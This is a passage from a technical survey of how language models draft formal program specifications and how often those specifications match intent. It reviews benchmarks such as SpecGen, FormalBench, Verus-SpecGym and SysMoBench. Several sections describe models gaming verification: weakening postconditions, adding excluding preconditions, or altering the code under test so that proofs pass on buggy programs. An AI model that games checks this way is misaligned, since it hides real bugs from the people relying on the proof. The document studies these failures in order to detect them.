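*SpecGen* (2024) describes an early system that relied heavily on repair. The system first had the model write a specification and correct it in conversation. If that failed, it made small changes to the specification and selected a version that the verifier accepted. It produced verifiable specifications for 279 of 385 programs, more than Houdini or Daikon. But this measure counts any specification the verifier accepts, so replacing "days < 30" with "days ≤ 30" just to make a proof succeed would count as progress.

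Suppose a model reads the manual and correctly specifies that the fee starts on day 30. The verifier returns the 1,000.00 account at 30 days as a counterexample. If the model can change only the specification, it can make the proof succeed in several ways.

| Revision | Result |
|---|---|
| Change "days < 30" to "days ≤ 30" | A misled specification |
| Require only a fee between 0.00 and 25.00 | A weak specification |
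| Add the precondition "days ≠ 30" | A proof that doesn't cover day 30 |

If the manual is right, the model has replaced a faithful specification with a worse one. This is bound to happen whenever the loop succeeds on faulty code. In the notation used earlier, a verifier accepts a specification S for an implementation I only if

Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(S).

S allows any behavior for inputs that the precondition excludes. If the code has a bug, Beh(I) contains some behavior b that is not in Beh(R), the set of intended behaviors. Every specification that passes must allow b, so none can equal Beh(R). The loop can end only in failure or with an unfaithful specification.

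Suppose a company has 100 routines, 5 of them with bugs, and the model's first drafts of the specifications are all faithful. The verifier proves 95 routines correct and fails on the other 5, so the company learns which routines have bugs. If the loop then "repairs" those 5 specifications, the company gets 100 successful proofs and no longer learns about the bugs.

A weak specification can pass verification even when the code is correct. Misu and colleagues describe a routine that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. A model wrote a postcondition that covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be some capital letter. The verifier accepted this postcondition, and also accepted "true", which requires nothing. Someone would have to strengthen the postcondition and loosen the precondition to fix the model's specification, but a successful proof doesn't show that either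 change is needed.

FormalBench judges a specification by how well it agrees with the code. Le-Cong and colleagues call a specification consistent if every property in it is true of the program, and complete if it includes every property that is true of the program. A specification that is both satisfies Beh(S) = Beh(I), so for the late fee, the specification copied from the code would get a perfect score. This is not a problem within FormalBench, because the researchers had checked by hand that all 700 programs were correct.

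Even with correct programs, the best setup passed the verifier only 16.6% of the time, and for programs with loops the rate was below 10%. Repair raised the success rate from about 16% to 20% and cut the failure rate from over 50% to under 30%. The estimated completeness of the specifications held steady, so the models apparently didn't achieve this just by weakening them. But after harmless changes to a program, such as renaming a variable, models failed in 27.2% to 39.2% of the cases where they had succeeded with the original. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the models' answers included some randomness.

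Repair was less successful in OSVBench, where a specification had to agree with the expert's. GPT-4o corrected 14.67% of its faulty specifications in the first round and 1.56% of those remaining in the second. The tasks differ too much from FormalBench's for a direct comparison, but in both benchmarks later rounds helped less than earlier ones.

### Repairing only the proof

Repair, like mining, is much safer for conditions that only help the proof, such as loop invariants. These conditions need a lot of repair. In the VeriFast study, the invariant was too weak in 25% of loop invariant errors, too strong in 20% and missing in 20%.

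More detailed feedback can help here. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) argues that a model gains little from learning only that its invariant failed. In the proposed system, a second model session translates the first session's reasoning into logical formulas, a solver checks each step, and the first session receives a report of the exact errors. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also calls a verifier's feedback essential but too coarse on its own, and warns that a candidate specification "may verify for the wrong reason".

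It is safest to fix the requirements in advance and let the loop change only the helper conditions. AutoSpec came close to this by taking the property to prove as an input. Li and colleagues similarly fixed the kernel's high-level properties, one of which is that a memory page with an owner is not free. If the models had written these properties too, a proof could have succeeded because a property was too weak to expose an error.

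AutoSpec+, the successor to AutoSpec, checks candidate specifications more systematically. It uses a verifier to check whether each candidate is legal, can be satisfied, and is adequate for the proof, then rejects or repairs those that fail (Wen, Junjie and colleagues, 2026, *Formally Specifying the Intended Behavior of the Program*). These checks should catch many of a model's mistakes, but they can't establish that the company wanted a fee on day 30.

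### Recovering rules from COBOL

Recent work on COBOL has mostly produced lists of rules and English summaries, which someone would still have to formalize. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) divides the work among four AI agents. One reads the old code, configuration files and any documents, and compiles an inventory of business rules. Each entry includes a description, the relevant lines of code, and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. The inventory also distinguishes rules the code states directly from implicit ones. A second agent arranges the rules in a graph of operations with preconditions and postconditions, and the remaining agents write and test a modern version.

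One rule the system recovered was an exception for suspended accounts. The old program blocks most orders on those accounts but allows orders to disconnect the service. A direct translation could easily lose such a rule.

Ahmed and Galib tested the system on eight invented programs of 195 to 310 lines. On average, the graph contained 92.3% of the rules on a reference list, and 90.2% of the rules in the graph were on the list. But the new programs passed only about 23% of their tests. Feedback sometimes made the programs worse. In a billing-dispute scenario, it reduced the score from 75.8% to 12.1%. These results came from GPT-4o-mini. With two stronger models, a single prompt produced better programs than the full pipeline.

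The 92.3% is weak evidence about intent, because GPT-4o drafted the reference rules from the same old code before one person edited them. The confidence ratings are also weak evidence, because they describe how clearly the agent could extract a rule. "No fee up to and including day 30" would probably get a high rating whether or not it was intended, because the condition is plain in the code.

COBOL also separates data definitions from instructions, and the definitions can change a result. A field with two decimal places drops any further digits unless the program specifies rounding, and a field without a sign stores −15.00 as 15.00. If the late-fee routine were in COBOL, omitting the sign from one declaration could turn a customer's 15.00 overpayment into a 15.00 debt.

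*CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its models each section of code with the relevant data definitions and explanations of them. The researchers used 3,764 AI-generated COBOL programs that had passed tests to train small models to write summaries. At a partner company, three experienced engineers rated summaries of 200 sections of business code from 1 to 4, without knowing which model had written them. The CoSTAR model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 3.20 for accuracy and 3.08 for completeness. The company's own model, with 235 billion parameters, averaged 3.06 and 2.85.

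The engineers judged accuracy against the code and its data definitions, so a summary that faithfully described a bug could count as accurate. One of the prompts used to prepare the training data includes an instruction not to infer business meaning unless it is explicitly stated. This is a sensible precaution against inventing intentions, but it means someone else must supply what the system was intended to do.

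*Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) seems to test intent more directly. Its system explains individual routines, then merges the explanations into accounts of whole files and projects. The researchers compared the results with the original developers' comments in 14 open-source projects. In a manual check of 54 routines, the explanations covered on average 77% of the comments' content and contained almost no invented claims.

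However, the researchers kept only comments that two of them agreed were accurate, which left 243 comments from 2,316 routines. If a comment gave day 30 as the start of a fee but the code below it started charging on day 31, they would have excluded the comment as inaccurate, although the system's owner would badly want to see it.

The same rule about day 30 helps test what success means in each project. In the last column, we assume that the manual is right and that a specification or summary copies "day 30 is free" from the code.

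| Project | Success means agreement with | Could the copied rule succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| *SpecGen* | The code | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, AutoSpec | The code and a property that someone supplied | Only if the property leaves day 30 open |
| Le-Cong and colleagues, FormalBench | The code | Yes |
| Lee and Heo, Expecto | Test results | Only if the tests omit day 30 or repeat the error |
| Li and colleagues, OSVBench | An expert specification, the closest of these to intent | No, if the expert followed the manual and a test version has the error |
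| Ahmed and Galib, AgentModernize | A reference list drafted from the code | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, CoSTAR | The code, or reference summaries of it | Yes |
| Lei and colleagues | Developers' comments that fit the code | Yes |

### Drafting the rules before showing the code

For a legacy system, the most useful change to the standard pipeline is to have the model draft the intended rules from documents before it receives the code. The A-7 team wrote its questions first for a similar reason. Each rule should quote the passage that supports it, and a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the document. This makes it harder for the model to substitute common billing practice for the company's own policy.

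A separate model session can then write a specification from the code without seeing the first draft. If the two drafts give the fees f₁ and f₂, a solver can search for an input where they differ:

f₁(balance, days, type) ≠ f₂(balance, days, type).

For the late fee, it could return the account with 1,000.00 outstanding at 30 days. The team could then ask the head of billing a specific question before anyone attempted a proof. Where the documents leave a gap, the team can provisionally use the rule from the code and label it "known only from the code".

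When the proof work starts, the pipeline can change invariants freely, but a person should approve any change to a precondition or postcondition, based on a reason from outside the code. The pipeline should also save each rejected version with its counterexample, because these files list places where the code may be wrong, even if the team can't investigate them immediately.

Limiting repair rounds is also sensible because the second round achieved little in OSVBench. After two failed attempts, a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the model needs help with the proof or has found a bug.

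The team should give each rule the same two entries as the mined rules, one for the code and one for intent, instead of a single confidence rating.

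## How often model-written specifications match the intent

A team that lets a model draft its specifications needs to know how often the drafts are wrong and whether a proof would reveal the errors. It can't learn this from success rates on programs already known to be correct. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested models in a situation closer to the billing company's, giving each model a written requirement and a program without saying whether the two agreed.

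### A test that includes wrong programs

The programs come from CodeContests, a public collection of programming contest problems and submitted solutions. For each of 500 problems, the researchers chose one correct C program and up to two incorrect ones, for a total of 903 incorrect programs. The programs average 33 lines. The incorrect ones run normally but return wrong answers for some inputs. Their bugs are mistakes that human programmers made, whereas many other experiments plant bugs in correct code.

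Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) wrote the specifications in ACSL, a notation for C programs. The models ran without thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, so they might do better in normal use. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification. A specification counted as verified only if every part of the proof succeeded within the 30-second limit.

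For the correct programs, the researchers compared three kinds of input.

| Input | Verified, all models (of 1,500) | Verified, GPT-5.5 (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 341 (22.73%) | 183 (36.60%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 (18.47%) | 126 (25.20%) |
| Requirement and the function's signature (the names and types of its inputs and output) | 139 (9.27%) | 52 (10.40%) |

So models that also read the requirement produced fewer successful proofs than models that read only the code. One of the problems helps explain this. It asks for the number of cells in a rhombus on a grid. The rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. When it also saw the problem, it followed the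 problem's own definition:

cells(1) = 1, and cells(n) = cells(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2.

The two versions agree for every n from 1 upward, but proving this requires induction, and Frama-C's automatic provers couldn't find the proof. The specification that failed is the better record of intent because a person can compare it with the problem line by line. The copied formula also covers n = 0, where it gives a rhombus of one cell, although the problem doesn't define that case.

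All the programs in this part of the study were correct, so copying the code did little harm. The 22.73% figure therefore measures how easy the specifications were to prove, and gives little evidence of how well models understand a requirement. Specifications for programs with loops passed much less often. With code-only input, the pass rate was about 61% for programs without loops, 17.65% for those with single loops and 5.23% for those with nested loops.

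### Sorting the specifications for wrong programs

For the 903 incorrect programs, the models received the requirement and the code. A faithful specification should make the proof fail here, but a proof can also fail because the specification is nonsense or lacks a loop invariant. Wang and colleagues therefore tested what each specification allows. A tool called E-ACSL turns a specification into checks that stop the program when it breaks a rule. The researchers ran each program with its checks on up to 40 contest tests, starting with those that the program gets wrong, and calculated two rates:

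wrong-accept rate = wrong answers that the checks allowed / all wrong answers tested

right-abort rate = right answers that the checks stopped / all right answers tested.

They combined these rates with the result of the proof.

| Category | Proof | Behavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful ("correct" in the study) | Fails | Allows less than 60% of the wrong answers |
| Wrong | Fails | Allows at least 60% of the wrong answers |
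| Weak | Succeeds | Allows at least 60% of the wrong answers and stops at most 10% of the right ones |
| Misled | Succeeds | Allows less than 60% of the wrong answers, or stops more than 10% of the right ones |
| Other | Either | Too few tests ran, or too many ran out of time |

A specification can count as faithful even if it accepts more than half of the wrong answers. The criteria also set no limit on how many right answers it can reject.

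The distinction between weak and misled specifications is also unreliable, as the late fee shows. Suppose the manual is right and 8 of the 40 tests are ordinary accounts at exactly 30 days, each owing enough for a fee. A specification that only requires a fee between 0.00 and 25.00 passes the proof and allows all 8 wrong fees, so it counts as weak. One with the precondition "days ≠ 30" also passes, but its checks stop all 8 runs, so it counts as misled. The rule "no fee up to and including day 30", copied from the code, counts as weak because it passes and allows all 8 wrong fees, although most readers would call it misled. A copied bug never triggers a check, because code can't break a rule that a verifier has correctly proved about it.

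The researchers also classified 150 specifications by hand. They found 48 misled ones, and the tests found 45, so the labels may work better in practice than this example suggests. Agreement on individual specifications was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The combined number of weak and misled specifications is more reliable than the split between them.

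### About a quarter were faithful

The table shows the results for the 903 incorrect programs.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 235 (26.02%) | 222 (24.58%) | 219 (24.25%) |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Other | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid notation | 176 | 413 | 390 |

GPT-5.5 made far fewer notation mistakes than the other two models but produced only slightly more specifications that the tests could confirm as faithful. Its true rate of faithful specifications may be higher, because it tended to write complicated ones with helper definitions that E-ACSL couldn't run, and some of the 303 unclassified specifications may be faithful. Even if all of them were, the rate would be about 60%.

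The most dangerous results are the misled and weak ones, because in both cases the verifier accepted a wrong program. With GPT-5.5 this happened 33 times, or for 3.7% of the incorrect programs, but the rate varies greatly with the type of program.

| Type of program | Wrongly accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrongly accepted, all three models |
|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 9 of 72 (12.5%) | 60 of 216 (27.8%) |
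| Branches but no loops | 9 of 121 (7.4%) | 67 of 363 (18.5%) |
| Single loops | 15 of 403 (3.7%) | 53 of 1,209 (4.4%) |
| Nested loops | 0 of 307 | 5 of 921 (0.5%) |

The late-fee routine, like many business rules, has branches but no loops, so 7.4% is a more relevant figure for it than 3.7%. Few faulty programs with nested loops were proved correct, but only because the models could hardly prove anything about such programs, right or wrong. Some of the 156 specifications in GPT-5.5's "wrong" row may be true of the faulty program, and their proofs may have failed only for lack of a suitable invariant. If so, an AI system that is better at writing proofs would prove those faulty programs correct against these specifications.

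### Drafting from the requirement first

Having the model write the intended rules before it sees the code seems a natural remedy. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this called RULER.

1. The model reads only the requirement and works out what the precondition and postcondition should be.
2. It then receives the code and writes the full specification.
3. Frama-C attempts the proof and returns its result or error message.
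4. A model acting as a judge decides whether the specification needs another revision, for up to three rounds.

Unlike the usual repair loop, RULER can stop while the proof is still failing if the judge rates the specification as matching the requirement. The results below combine all three models.

| Method | Correct programs verified (of 1,500) | Faithful specifications for incorrect programs (of 2,709) |
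|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 277 (18.47%) | 676 (24.95%) |
| RULER without repair | 248 (16.53%) | 680 (25.10%) |
| RULER with repair | 364 (24.27%) | 799 (29.49%) |

Drafting first made almost no difference by itself. Adding repair helped, but much of the gain came from fixing notation. Among GPT-5.5's specifications for incorrect programs, the share with valid notation rose from about 81% to 94%, while the number of faithful specifications fell from 256 to 251. The number of faithful specifications peaked after the first round of repair and then dropped, which suggests that the judge often failed to end the repair once a specification was good.

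This weakens the case for drafting rules from documents before showing a model the code, but doesn't refute it. RULER merges its draft with what it learns from the code into a single specification, so any disagreement between the two disappears. A team that keeps both drafts and uses a solver to find differences would still see the conflict over day 30. The study didn't test how well that arrangement works.

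### Asking for a verdict in English

A model can also judge a program without writing a formal specification. HoarePrompt, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues adapted to C, has a model work through the program and describe in English what is true at each point. The model then decides whether the program meets the requirement.

The researchers tested this on 200 correct and 357 incorrect programs. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 175 of the correct programs and 23 of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect programs, was about 91%. It was 77% with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 70% with GPT-5.4-mini. The best result for formal specifications was about 31%, from GPT-5.5 using RULER with repair.

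A balanced accuracy of 31% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because of how the specifications were scored. When a proof failed on an incorrect program, the specification earned credit only if the tests had also classed it as faithful. A company that looked only at whether the proof succeeded would judge programs more accurately. On the full set of programs, GPT-5.5's specifications from a single prompt led to proofs for 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 incorrect ones, a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

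HoarePrompt would still be far ahead, mainly because most correct programs never got a proof. For a first search through old code, an English explanation with a verdict is therefore more informative than an automatic attempt to write a formal specification. But the explanation gives no guarantee, and like the formal method it needs a written requirement to compare the code with.

### Specifications written without any code

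If a faulty program can mislead a model, withholding the program should remove that danger. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the written statements of 581 contest problems, without solutions, and had them write specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The agents could run the verifier, read its documentation and revise their work for up to 75 minutes, at a cost of up to $2.50 per problem.

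A specification succeeded only if it did four things on every test:

- accept valid inputs;
- reject invalid inputs;
- accept right answers;
- reject wrong answers.

The paper illustrates the last of these with the problem of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the position contain 20 would also accept position 3.

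Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants on the website Codeforces designed to break each other's programs after those programs had passed the official tests. Hacks exposed specification errors that the official tests missed, and they tend to test boundary cases like day 30.

The best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that specifications accept what they should. Nearly 19 percentage points of that score would have come from specifications that also accept bad inputs or wrong answers.

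These scores are much higher than the 26% in Wang and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The agents here had tools and more time, and they didn't have to supply loop invariants or prove anything about a program. The absence of a faulty program may have helped too, but neither study tested that separately.

A model can solve a problem and still specify it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (81.8%). A program has to produce the right answer, but a specification also has to exclude every wrong one and state which inputs are valid.

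Model review missed many errors in the specifications. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of the 191 specifications (25.7%) in which the tests had found a definite error. A team that uses a model to check model-written specifications should expect some errors to remain, especially if the same model wrote them.

For mathematics, a similar dataset called *FaithformBench* (2026) contains 153,408 translations of reasoning steps into the language of the proof assistant Lean, all produced by four small models that specialize in this task. Some of the original steps are intact and others were deliberately changed, so researchers can see how the translation changes when its source does. This matters for company rules too, because a translator that tidies up an odd sentence in the manual may remove an exception the company intended. But a step in a mathematical argument has an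 agreed meaning and no existing code that might conflict with it, so the dataset can't provide an error rate for program specifications.

The 2026 study *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* is closer to the subject, but it too starts from complete descriptions. Wang and colleagues had models write specifications for the proof assistant Rocq from the task descriptions in HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises.

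### Real systems and textbook protocols

Contest programs are small and run alone. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on eleven real systems in which several threads or computers act at once. The systems range from a simple operating-system lock to the part of ZooKeeper that elects a leader among a group of servers, and they contain between 175 and 5,360 lines of code. The models described each system in TLA+, a language that represents a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them.

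SysMoBench gives each specification four scores, all expressed as percentages.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the specification is valid TLA+ |
| Runtime | How many of its steps a model checker can execute without an error |
| Conformance | How many of the code's steps, as recorded in real runs, the specification reproduces |
| Invariants | How many required properties hold in the states that the checker explores, such as "at most one thread holds the lock" |

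In the 2025 experiments, models described the simple lock well. For Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, three of the four models failed to write valid TLA+ from a basic prompt. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 7.69% for conformance. Models that received recorded runs instead of code never produced a specification that passed the runtime stage.

In May 2026, SIGOPS, a professional association for operating systems researchers, published results for newer models. Syntax scores were close to 100%, but conformance scores averaged about 46% and invariant scores about 41%. Invariant scores ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25% overall on two of the more complex systems.

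Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper used valid notation but contained two errors, one of them in how it recorded votes. During an election, each ZooKeeper server keeps a table of the votes it has received, with one entry per sender. If server 2 votes for A and later for B, the new vote replaces the old one. The specification instead added each new vote to a set without removing the old one. Any later step that counts votes to check for a majority could then work from a state that never occurs in ZooKeeper.

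Besides being too permissive about votes, the specification was too strict about election rounds, which are numbered. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. The specification allowed a server to process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's, so it blocked this very common sequence.

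Both errors follow patterns common in textbooks on formal methods. In a more extreme case, the same researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. The result looked polished and ran without errors, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about Etcd.

Recall of this kind is especially dangerous for legacy systems, which often contain local variations on familiar ideas. A model that has seen many billing programs might supply the usual grace period instead of the company's own. The variation may also be intentional. Etcd, for example, deliberately departs from the Raft paper in how it adds and removes servers, so someone comparing the code with the recalled specification could mistake that design for a bug.

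### The agent with full scores

The same article reports that Specula, an agent specialized in writing TLA+, gets full scores for conformance and invariants on all the current SysMoBench tasks. It also found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were already good at writing these specifications. These agents can explore the code, decide what to include and work through the whole process of writing a specification, whereas a model given a single prompt has to write a correct one after reading the code once.

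This is a major improvement over an average of 46%, and it shows that the poor scores were not a fixed limit of language models. Specula's developers also work on SysMoBench, so the agent may suit these tasks better than others. A full score covers only the behavior in the recorded runs. In one run, the test of a lock had no data on one operation because the program had never performed it. The researchers check each recorded step separately, which made the gap visible. The specifications also simplify some data. For example, Etcd has a complete log of entries, but a specification may keep only the log's length and the election term number of its last entry.

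Even perfect conformance shows only that a specification agrees with the code, not that it matches the intent. Cheng and colleagues write that a model of a system "does not necessarily capture requirements of the design". If ZooKeeper counted votes wrongly, a conforming specification would have to count them wrongly too. In the late-fee example, "day 30 is free" would conform perfectly whether or not that was the intended rule.

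SysMoBench includes some intent, which people supply as descriptions of the invariants each system must satisfy. A language model only adapts these descriptions to the names used in each specification. If a specification follows the code closely but breaks one of the invariants, the code may have a bug. Model-written specifications reproduced known bugs in five of the systems this way.

*Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), from the software testing company Antithesis, describes a more ambitious project with the same division of labor. The company used Claude Fable 5.2 to derive TLA+ specifications from the code of two Raft libraries, etcd's and HashiCorp's. People decided which features to include and which scenarios to check, reviewed the safety properties and made one correction to the specification. Rounds of testing, model checking and attempted proofs exposed bugs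 in the code and gaps in the specifications.

The finished proofs show that the designs of both libraries, with the necessary fixes and workarounds, satisfy Raft's main safety properties. One is that servers never elect two leaders for the same term. Antithesis could take these properties from the published work on Raft, so it had an independent standard for judging the code. A billing company repeating the exercise would have to find its own standard.

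### Models can infer some unwritten rules

Research on finding bugs gives more reason than the results so far to think that a model can infer intent nobody has written down. To recognize a logic bug, a model must have some idea of the unwritten rule that the program breaks. The December 2026 study by Anthropic, in which the simplest of four approaches worked best, covered both past logic bugs and flaws that nobody had reported yet.

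This suggests that owners of old systems can start by asking direct questions about the code instead of building an elaborate pipeline. The evidence concerns violations, though. A model may notice that a negative late fee makes no sense but not know whether the right fee is zero or the routine should never receive such an account.

The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) states the rules it infers explicitly. It reads Python code and its documentation, then proposes properties that one or more functions should have. A testing tool then generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks a property. For the late fee, a reasonable property would be that a larger balance never leads to a smaller fee for the same customer type and number of days. The existing routine satisfies this on every day, so the property wouldn't reveal any error on day 30.

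A model can infer such a property from common sense and general knowledge. These don't settle the choice between day 30 and day 31, because both are sensible and thousands of companies use each. The most a model can usefully do in that case is report that the manual and the code disagree.

### What better models and agents have changed

In 2025, models often couldn't write valid TLA+ for a complex system, but by May 2026 most leading models could. An agent can now write specifications that match the recorded behavior of all eleven SysMoBench systems. This is progress toward what a company needs if it wants to preserve its system's current behavior.

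Progress on intent is harder to measure. In Wang and colleagues' study, the strongest model produced only slightly more specifications confirmed as faithful than the next best, and repair slightly reduced that number. But the models ran with thinking mode off and without the freedom that coding agents have. Agarwal and colleagues tested agents, and the best one still failed on more than a fifth of problems with complete written statements. Neither study included Claude Fable 5.2, the model Antithesis used, so current error rates could be considerably lower. But no model can eliminate errors where the available evidence supports two different rules.

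Contest problems suit this research because each has a clear statement, a large set of tests and many wrong solutions written by people. Undocumented business systems differ from them in ways that mostly make the task harder.

| | Contest problem | Undocumented business system |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Complete, with definitions and limits on the input | Partial, out of date or missing |
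| Size | About 33 lines in Wang and colleagues' study | Often many thousands of lines, plus stored data |
| Right answer | Known for every test | In dispute, or known only from the program |
| Typical bugs | Any mistake that fails a test | Mostly those that years of use didn't expose |
| Purpose | Unrelated to any company's history | May depend on old contracts, laws and habits |

Old systems could be easier to specify correctly than the programs in Wang and colleagues' set, which the researchers chose so that nearly two thirds are wrong. A billing program that has worked for 20 years is probably right about most accounts, so a specification copied from it would be too. How much a successful proof should reassure an owner depends partly on how many of the company's routines are wrong to begin with.

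For these reasons, a company shouldn't use 26% or 77.8% as an estimate for its own code. It could get a more relevant figure from bugs it has already fixed. For each bug, the team would give the model the routine as it was before the fix and the documents that existed then, but withhold the bug report and the later code. If the bug was a wrong fee for one customer type, the team would check whether the model's rule repeats the error, leaves that fee unspecified or conflicts with the error. Thirty such cases would give only a rough rate, and bugs that somebody noticed may be easier to recognize than those still in the system. But the cases would involve the company's own rules, and somebody there would already have decided what the right behavior was.

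## Testing a candidate specification before proving anything

The billing team can use an error rate to estimate how many of its draft specifications are wrong, but not to identify which ones. It can find many of the faulty drafts before anyone works on a proof. The quickest check takes seconds, and the most laborious involves rebuilding the whole program. These checks can find a bug that a specification has copied from the code only if some of the evidence comes from outside the code.

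### Checking that the preconditions can be met

The quickest check is whether any input satisfies the precondition. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for a commercial verifier, gives the example of a rule that assumes both x > 2 and x < 1. No number satisfies both, so the rule passes whatever the program does.

Adding the assertion "false" to a program can often reveal contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the verifier proves "false", the assumptions must contradict each other. Silva and colleagues use this probe but warn that a failed proof doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, because the verifier may fail to find a contradiction. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to draft specifications for Rust programs. The underlying verifier accepts even the precondition "false", so the tool keeps a draft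 only if the proof succeeds at first and then fails after the tool inserts a probe. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023) shows that Dafny can warn programmers about contradictory assumptions while they edit.

Automatic tools produce many such preconditions. Misu and colleagues examined the specifications that a verifier had accepted from Houdini, the template-based miner. In 90.7% of those with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps them all, including ones that contradict each other. Most of Houdini's apparent lead over language models therefore came from specifications that apply to no valid input.

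A single rule can be vacuous even when the precondition is fine. "Every request gets an acknowledgment" is true of any system that never makes a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a report by IBM researchers that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. For the late fee, "customers of type GOV pay nothing" would also pass vacuously, because the type is a single letter and no customer can have type GOV.

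For a business system, the best evidence that a precondition can be met is a real case that meets it. The billing team can check the precondition against every account in the ledger and count the accounts it excludes. "The balance is at least 0" excludes every customer who has overpaid, and "days ≠ 30" excludes every account at exactly 30 days. Both preconditions can still be met by other accounts, so the vacuity probe would not flag either one.

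A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents a system that checks AI-written programs against the original request. One request for an online store includes free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the total. With shipping, an order of $49.99 costs $54.98, but an order of $50.00 costs $50.00, so no program can obey both rules. The system found the conflict in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code existed. Such a specification can't give false assurance, because every program fails it, but the conflict may reveal that two source documents disagree.

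The team should also check that the verifier received the original program. Among 14,936 accepted specifications, Misu and colleagues found 840 that came with altered code. In 657 of these, the language model had modified the body of the method it was supposed to describe.

### Trying right and wrong answers

The team can next test the specification on examples. For each input, it needs a right output and at least one wrong one. Two rates summarize the results:

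acceptance rate = right outputs that the specification accepts / all right outputs tested

rejection rate = wrong outputs that the specification rejects / all wrong outputs tested.

The acceptance rate for correct behavior and the rejection rate for incorrect behavior are the complements of the right-abort and wrong-accept rates that Wang and colleagues used. A low acceptance rate means the specification forbids correct behavior, and a low rejection rate means it is too weak to exclude incorrect behavior. Both rates are needed because a specification that allows everything has a perfect acceptance rate, and one that forbids everything has a perfect rejection rate.

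A wrong output reveals that a specification is too weak only if the specification accepts it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a problem in which paired numbers must have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even. Testing it with (2, 4) wouldn't reveal the error, because it rejects that pair, but it wrongly accepts (3, 6). On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification so complicated that it rejected correct solutions, which testing with right answers would reveal.

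Misu and colleagues built a tool for this kind of test, Spec-Harness, which scores the precondition and the postcondition separately.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Share of right outputs accepted |
| Postcondition completeness | Share of wrong outputs rejected |
| Precondition correctness | Share of valid inputs admitted |
| Precondition completeness | Share of inputs that make the method fail that the precondition excludes |

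For each test, Spec-Harness replaces the body of a Java method with a stub that fixes one input and one output. A verifier then tries to prove that the specification allows this pair and, separately, that the specification forbids it. If neither proof succeeds, the test doesn't count. The researchers used five input-output pairs for each method and changed each output in up to five ways. When the output was a whole number, they tried 0 and the values 1 or 2 away from the correct one.

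They ran the tool on nearly all of the 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. About 65% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs, 40% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, and only 35.6% did both. Nearly a fifth (18.9%) accepted every right output but rejected less than a quarter of the wrong ones. The 22.7% of specifications with no postcondition scored 0.

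The scores are only a rough guide. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications by hand, and their ratings of adequacy matched the tool's in 67 cases. Most disagreements concerned preconditions that reject valid inputs, a problem the combined postcondition score can miss.

Coding agents wrote better specifications when they could see the scores. Codex's share of adequate specifications, measured on tests it had not seen, rose from 60% to 75% for one collection of methods and from 25% to 41% for another. Claude Code improved too, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier within ten tool calls, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

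### Where the right answers come from

Misu and colleagues got their right answers by running a reference program they trusted. The equivalent for a legacy system would be to run the old program, but that can make a bad specification look better than a good one.

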